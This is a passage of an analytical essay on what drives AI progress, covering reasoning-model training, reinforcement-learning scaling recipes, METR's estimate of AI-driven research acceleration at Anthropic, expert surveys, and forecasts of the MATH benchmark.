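Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule favored very large models, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Each company tests its models on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the losses, as oaoage notes.

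Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model more than three years older. Some of those Claude models were among the best in the world when they came out, so a bigger final training run can't be the main reason they outperform GPT-4.

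Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's compute have typically been too high. If so, statistical studies that relied on them have probably attributed too much of Anthropic's progress to compute and too little to its methods.

His statement still leaves compute a large indirect role. The limit of 10^26 applies to training a released model, not to the experiments that came before it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could use most of its chips to find better methods, and the result would appear in these figures as algorithmic progress. Kaplan is an interested party, though his claim about compute is specific enough that it would be embarrassing to get wrong.

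Neither company says how many changes produced its gains, or whether most of the gains came from better data. Microsoft AI (2026) gives a little more detail about MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it built without training on a stronger model's outputs. It describes "empirically-driven iterative improvements" to architecture and data, followed by many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. This is close to the accumulation account. But Microsoft AI claims only to match models of similar size, so its experience may be a poor guide to what it takes to lead the field.

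### The ingredients of reasoning models

OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025, even though their pretraining loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely.

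As with AlexNet and the transformer, the parts are older than the system that made them famous:

| Ingredient | What it does | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient learning | Makes rewarded outputs more likely | Williams, 1992 |
| Written-out reasoning | Produces intermediate steps before the answer | Ling and colleagues, 2017; Nye and colleagues, 2021; Wei and colleagues, 2022 |
| Learning from one's own solutions | Trains a model on its reasoning where the answer came out right | Zelikman and colleagues, 2022 |
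| Rewards from automatic checks | Rewards programs that pass their tests | Le and colleagues, 2022 |
| GRPO | Scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, without a second network to judge it | Shao and colleagues, February 2024 |

Writing out the reasoning improved models' answers even without new training. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples in the prompt for PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the same prompts.

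OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 about 74%. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason, but it did not publish the training method.

DeepSeek published one in January 2025. It applied GRPO directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, with simple rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. This training produced R1-Zero and raised the model's score on the same contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. The full R1 added some training on worked examples and roughly matched o1. DeepSeek had also tried two more elaborate methods, scoring each reasoning step and searching through a tree of possible steps, but gave up on both.

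One likely reason nobody had used this apparently simple recipe two years earlier is that reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers if the model sometimes produces them. When DeepSeek's team ran similar training on a much smaller model, with 32 billion weights, it reached 47% on AIME. The same model reached 72.6% when it learned from R1's written solutions instead. Reasoning training therefore seems to have depended on years of earlier work that made base models larger and better.

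### The size of the gain

Comparing models that had the same loss before post-training gives a rough idea of what post-training added. The capability scores below are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
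| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of that difference. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but with no reasoning training it scored 12 points below o3. On these tests, OpenAI gained less from a bigger base model than from its work on reasoning.

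The comparison doesn't isolate a single idea, though. o3 had more post-training than GPT-4o, different post-training data, and much more computation for each answer. o3 also scored 6.5 points higher than o1, which suggests that some of the improvement came after the first reasoning model.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That is close to the transformer's 7.2x gain in Ho's earlier statistical study, so by this measure reasoning models belong among the landmarks. But the estimate applies best to subjects that reasoning training targets, such as mathematics and science. As with InstructGPT, the gain would be smaller on other tests. The estimate also covers only training compute. A reasoning model may write thousands of extra tokens for a hard question, so part of its improvement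 depends on extra compute each time someone uses it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. It made no difference whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. On that evidence, pretraining and everything else have contributed about equally since reasoning models appeared. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to the leading closed models.

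### Reinforcement-learning details that change the ceiling

Many claimed gains from reinforcement learning failed when others retested them, which raises the question of which parts of the recipe do matter. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows:

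R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the accuracy before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. A change to the recipe can raise the ceiling or just help the model approach the same ceiling with less compute.

In an invented example, two recipes both start at 20% accuracy with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 61% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first leads 36% to 30% after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails 51% to 57% after 30,000. A team that tested both only at the smaller budget would choose the worse recipe for a long run.

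| Choice in the recipe | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's output layer | Raises the ceiling |
| Type of loss function | Raises or lowers the ceiling |
| Larger model, or room for longer reasoning | Raises the ceiling |
| How to average the loss over tokens and answers | Changes efficiency |
| How to normalize the rewards | Changes efficiency |
| Order and selection of problems | Changes efficiency |
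| How to overlap writing answers with updating weights | Changes efficiency |

Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's output layer was a small engineering change, but it had one of the biggest effects. The software that writes the model's answers and the software that trains it compute slightly different probabilities, and 32-bit arithmetic reduces the mismatch. The change raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that no amount of extra training with the old setting would have matched in that experiment.

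Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, mostly methods that others had already published, into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve to the early part of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it predicted the later results well. When they removed components from the recipe one at a time, most versions still approached a similar ceiling, though some got there more slowly. They tested mainly on mathematics and on problems like those used in training, so the results don't show whether the same details matter for other abilities. The results suggest that after o1 and R1, reasoning models improved through the same kind of patient tuning as the rest of deep learning.

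### One speed-up at each company, or help from AI?

If reasoning models were a landmark, the pace of progress should have changed when they arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend on four measures, judging each trend by how well it predicted later models. On three measures, the best fit used separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, and the reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, a single straight line fitted best. The three measures that showed faster progress consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers easily.

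The timing is only approximate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best capability score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1. A break point fitted to so few models could easily be off by that much. Models also changed in several ways around then, including longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so we can't tell from the data which change mattered most.

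Progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up later. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

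METR's main estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's model improvement is 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways to analyze the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems that help with research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

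In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, observing that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't change until it doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should need a different cause.

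A weakness of this explanation is that Anthropic adopted reasoning well before its progress sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an extended reasoning mode, came out in February 2025. It had about the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and scored 140 against 130, a gain of about 15 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives Anthropic's recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 given the 1.9x speedup. The first Claude reasoning model was therefore on the old trend. For nostalgebraist to be right, scaling up reinforcement learning later must have mattered much more than adopting it. That could well be true, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show it.

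A single larger model could also explain some of the change. dprkay redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that it fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone using only the public models could argue for a jump without lasting acceleration, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out.

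METR's explanation also requires a great deal of help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Growth in effective compute comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each normally supplies half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods normally supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
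2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, the contribution of labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up. For a speed-up of two to three times, that means four to nine times as much labor.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the amount of help must keep growing just to hold the new pace.

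Cotra estimates about 10x as much effective labor today, but is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Both explanations may be partly right. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has added a lot of research labor, but thinks some of the faster progress came because reinforcement learning made improvements easier to find. That part of the speed-up should fade, whereas a speed-up driven by AI research labor could continue or grow. Companies could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it rivals spending on pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total compute. By nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's faster trend has stayed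 roughly straight since 2024, so it doesn't yet show any fading.

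## Expert surveys and forecasts that turned on a breakthrough

Several surveys have asked AI researchers what drove progress. Forecasters have also predicted specific results, and these predictions are easier to check than opinions about the past. The most detailed record concerns a mathematics test whose creators thought solving it would require new algorithms.

### Progress with half the inputs

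AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received full or partial responses from 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts asked some of them to estimate how much less progress there would have been if one input to AI research had been scarcer.

| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
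| Hardware | Computing costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Data | Half as much effort on the size and availability of training datasets | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms over the past decade | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much money | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

Hardware ranks first, but the hypothetical reduction was also larger for hardware than for funding. Respondents were asked to imagine computing four times as expensive as it really became, but only a halving of funding. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and hardware.

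The answers can't be read as shares of the credit. If contributions added up, someone who credited algorithms with half of all progress would answer 25%, because halving that half removes a quarter of the total. The median answer of 50% would then mean that algorithms accounted for all progress, and the answer for data would mean that data did too. Respondents may have thought that the inputs depend on each other, so that having less of one makes the others less useful, or they may have misread the question.

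Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six venues. Hardware again came first, but algorithms fell from a tie for second place in 2022 to near the bottom, alongside researcher effort. A decade of history can't have changed that much in 14 months, so the ranking of the lower inputs isn't very reliable. So many answers were exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some people misunderstood the question. They still think the fairly even spread of answers is evidence against the common view that cheap computing was the dominant cause.

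An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked how unlimited computing resources would affect the pace of research. About 51% of participants thought progress would at least double. This is a strong endorsement of compute, though nearly half expected less than a doubling.

The surveys are useful evidence that researchers see several inputs as important, but they provide little evidence about whether the ideas came in large or small steps, because none of the questions separates a single breakthrough like the transformer from many small refinements. The 2022 wording even encouraged respondents to think of algorithmic progress as "conceptual insights". Half of the 2023 respondents had also worked in their area for five years or less, so they started after both AlexNet and the transformer were introduced.

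### Doubts about scaling current methods

A panel report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), included a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the sample were academics and 19% worked at companies, so most respondents worked outside the companies that train the largest models.

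The result depends on what counts as a current approach. TechSpot reported it as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models. Someone could share that doubt and still expect reinforcement learning, better data and a few years of tuning to be enough. But many respondents thought something specific was missing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% thought any system that approaches human reasoning would need symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic.

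In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. In his account, people first tried many things to see what worked, then had a pretraining recipe that reliably improved with more compute and data. Companies liked the recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest. He thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers", because data is finite and another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything.

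The labels "age of research" and "age of scaling" describe what companies spent money on better than they describe where the gains came from. The Chinchilla rule and the first reasoning models both date from the age of scaling. Most of the transformer's estimated gain also came in those years, though the paper introducing it appeared in the age of research. Sutskever also has a stake in this account, since he now runs a company that promotes itself as taking a different technical approach.

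Progress since then has been faster than cautious timelines predicted. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found a median estimate of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is a chance of about 6% per year. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

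This shows that the successors of 2025's systems could go much further than most experts expected. The 76% may still be right, because solving famous problems is not the same as general intelligence. Supporters of symbolic methods can also point out that a formal proof checker, which is a rule-based system, verified the Navier–Stokes result.

Sutskever's account is harder to judge. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster only three months after the interview, which seems to count against the idea that pretraining was running out. But he had named an improved form of pretraining as one possible way forward. Kaplan's statement that better algorithms dominated recent progress also fits a return to research. Sutskever forecast that an AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, so that prediction is still unresolved.

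### The MATH benchmark and its forecasters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model tested, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights trained on extra mathematics exercises, solved 6.9%. GPT-3, more than 100 times as large, solved 5.2% when given a few examples. On a sample of 20 problems, a doctoral student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

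Making GPT-2 larger raised its score only slightly, from 5.4% with 0.1 billion weights to 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that it would take around 10^35 weights, which is impractical, and concluded that the field would probably need "new algorithmic advancements".

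In their paper, extra training on mathematics exercises let the smallest GPT-2 roughly match a GPT-3 model 130 times its size, which hinted that something simpler might work. Another result misleadingly suggested otherwise, as the models became less accurate when they wrote out their steps before answering.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best score on it through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022, and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure surprisingly high. But the best score on June 30, 2022 was already 50.3%, achieved by Minerva, a model Google announced that day (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*).

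Poor effort doesn't explain the miss. Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, but Eli Lifland, one of the participants, later thought that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast without the limit. Its forecast for 2026, four years after the score was reached, put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile.

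### Where Minerva's 50% came from

Minerva began as PaLM, Google's existing general language model. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing formulas, which earlier data pipelines had often stripped out. At test time they showed the model four worked solutions so that it would write out its own steps.

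They then had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common final answer. Voting works because wrong attempts usually produce many different answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5%. One attempt will usually fail, but the most common answer among 64 attempts will almost always be correct.

The table gives accuracy on MATH for three sizes of model.

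| | 8 billion weights | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| With mathematical text (Minerva) | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| With voting as well | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

Training on mathematical text raised the largest Minerva model's score by 24.8 points, and voting raised it by another 16.7. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the dataset their main novelty. With voting, the smallest Minerva model scored almost three times as high as the largest PaLM.

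Size mattered much more once the model had seen the right text. Going from 8 to 540 billion weights added 7.3 points to PaLM's score and 19.5 to Minerva's without voting. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders in which size and text could be added, attributes 13.4 points to the increase in size and 18.7 to the text. This probably understates what the text could do for a large model, since the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion tokens of it and the smallest on 164 billion.

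Every row in the table uses written-out steps, so their contribution is unknown. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) notes that writing out steps helped greatly on school problems and raised PaLM's scores on other tasks by roughly 5 to 25 points. The same technique had hurt GPT-2 and GPT-3 a year earlier, probably because those models were too weak to follow their own reasoning.

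Lewkowycz and colleagues found little sign that Minerva had memorized the test. They searched the web pages for 100 problems that the 62-billion-weight model answered most confidently and found none of them. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 others did not systematically lower its accuracy.

The 2021 prediction's claim about size held up well. PaLM had 360 times as many weights as the best GPT-2, and extending the 2021 trend line to a model that large gives a score of about 10%. PaLM scored 8.8%. More than scale was necessary, though whether written-out reasoning and voting count as "new algorithmic advancements" is partly a matter of taste. The mistake was to assume that the other improvements needed would be difficult and slow to arrive. They were better text, four examples in a prompt and a vote, and all were in place within 16 months.

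### MATH after Minerva

In July 2022, Steinhardt's research group spent an hour forecasting the MATH score for June 2023, and one of its two methods was to extend the trend. Scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, a pace that would lead to 85%. But progress on a test usually slows after a first big jump, and at 60% of the earlier pace, the score would reach 71%.

The other method listed possible improvements and estimated what each might add:

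| Possible improvement | Estimated gain | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among answers | 8 points | Worth about 10 points, but it used training data the contest didn't allow |
| More mathematical text | 5 points | The new record-holder had less of it than Minerva in its final training |
| A larger, better-trained base model | about 6 points | GPT-4 was probably both |
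| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5 points | Perhaps 8 points, from training on correct worked solutions |

Allowing for the chance that some of these wouldn't happen, the group's middle estimate was a gain of 21 points, which again gave 71%. Steinhardt's final median forecast was 73%, and the actual result was 69.6%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he judged his reasoning good but not great. For instance, he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. The list was wrong in several places, but the errors largely canceled out.

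In July 2022 forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a score of 83% on the test in 2024 and 88% in 2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 95% in September 2024, which left almost no room for improvement, and researchers moved on to harder competitions. Voting is still in use. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses a vote among 16 answers as the baseline for three reasoning models on 150 competition problems.

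### Forecasts based on pretraining alone

People expected progress on MATH to require a breakthrough, but existing methods were nearly enough. In late 2024, many observers made the opposite mistake. They concluded that AI progress as a whole was about to slow because larger pretraining runs seemed to be bringing smaller improvements. Few gave dated numbers that could be scored like the MATH forecasts, but OpenAI's later disclosures show how accurate such a forecast would have been.

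Someone inside OpenAI who extrapolated the nearly flat trend in pretraining loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would have expected very little progress over the next year. A more optimistic forecaster who knew that a much larger base model was coming might have predicted something like GPT-4.5. o3 would have surprised both, because it did far better than GPT-4.5 on tests through reasoning training, whose gains pretraining loss didn't measure.

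METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) avoids this problem by defining progress differently. It notes that researchers had often used loss to decide when two models perform equally well, and that this misses reasoning models. Its own definition uses a hypothetical panel of experts who compare models using benchmarks and other tests. That measure is vaguer, but it would count gains from any source.

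A broader trend would also have predicted 2024 better. A forecaster who extended the trend in overall test scores would have expected continued progress, because those scores already reflected earlier gains from prompting, data and post-training. The forecaster would still have underestimated the speed of progress, because the best scores began to rise faster that year.

### Listing breakthroughs or extending the trend

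People who credit progress to landmark breakthroughs tend to forecast by asking what current systems lack and when someone will supply it. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned this way about the MATH benchmark, as did the AAAI survey respondents who thought symbolic methods were necessary. This approach can identify a real obstacle, but it fails when the obstacle is easier to overcome than it looks or when systems don't need what they supposedly lack.

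Forecasting from a list of required breakthroughs tends to make progress look slower as the list gets longer. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs five new ideas and gives each an even chance of arriving within five years. If the ideas are independent, the chance of getting all five in that time is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But a single advance may supply several of them, and some may be unnecessary. If any three were enough, the chance would be 50% on the same assumptions.

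Forecasters who credit accumulated engineering usually extend a trend. The trend already includes the effects of past breakthroughs, so they don't have to identify the next one. In *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) found that improvements in speedrunning records, the fastest times for completing video games, follow a power law. They used this pattern to predict records more accurately than the simplest forecast, which assumes no change.

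In 2021, MATH had almost no history suitable for extrapolating a trend. The only line available showed how scores rose with model size under similar training methods, so it contained no past breakthroughs. Other tests would have been a better guide. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, had risen almost exactly as MATH scores later did. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed out that they went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction.

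Even with a long history of progress, forecasters have to decide whether the rate will hold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but its scenarios for the next decade use yearly gains of 2x and 8x, which compound to a thousandfold and a billionfold improvement over ten years. Some past gains also needed growing compute, so the trend could weaken if compute budgets stopped growing.

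A trend is a more reliable guide to the future when many separate advances produced it. Suppose important advances arrive at random, on average once a year. The chance of a five-year period with none is e^(−5), or less than 1%, and the next five years will probably resemble the last five. If they arrive on average once every five years, the chance of none in the next five is e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%, so a forecast that extends the trend could easily be far too high or far too low.
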